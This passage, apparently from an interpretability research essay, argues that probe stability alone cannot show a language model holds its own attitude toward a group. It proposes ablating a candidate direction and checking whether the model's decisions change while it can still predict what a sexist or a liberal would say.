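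Stability is also not enough, because a probe that only detects words gives very stable readings. So would a probe that detects what most people think of a group, if the model knows this in every context. A better test would also check whether the attitude is the model's own. Researchers could look for a direction whose readings stay the same across ordinary conversations and predict the model's decisions about a group, then ablate it. If the direction represents the model's own attitude, those decisions should change, but the model should still be able to predict what a sexist or a liberal would say. If the model lost that ability too, the direction would more likely represent shared knowledge of the stereotype. The 1950s request that Bouchouchi and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model could be used to test this ability, because it asks for other people's views.
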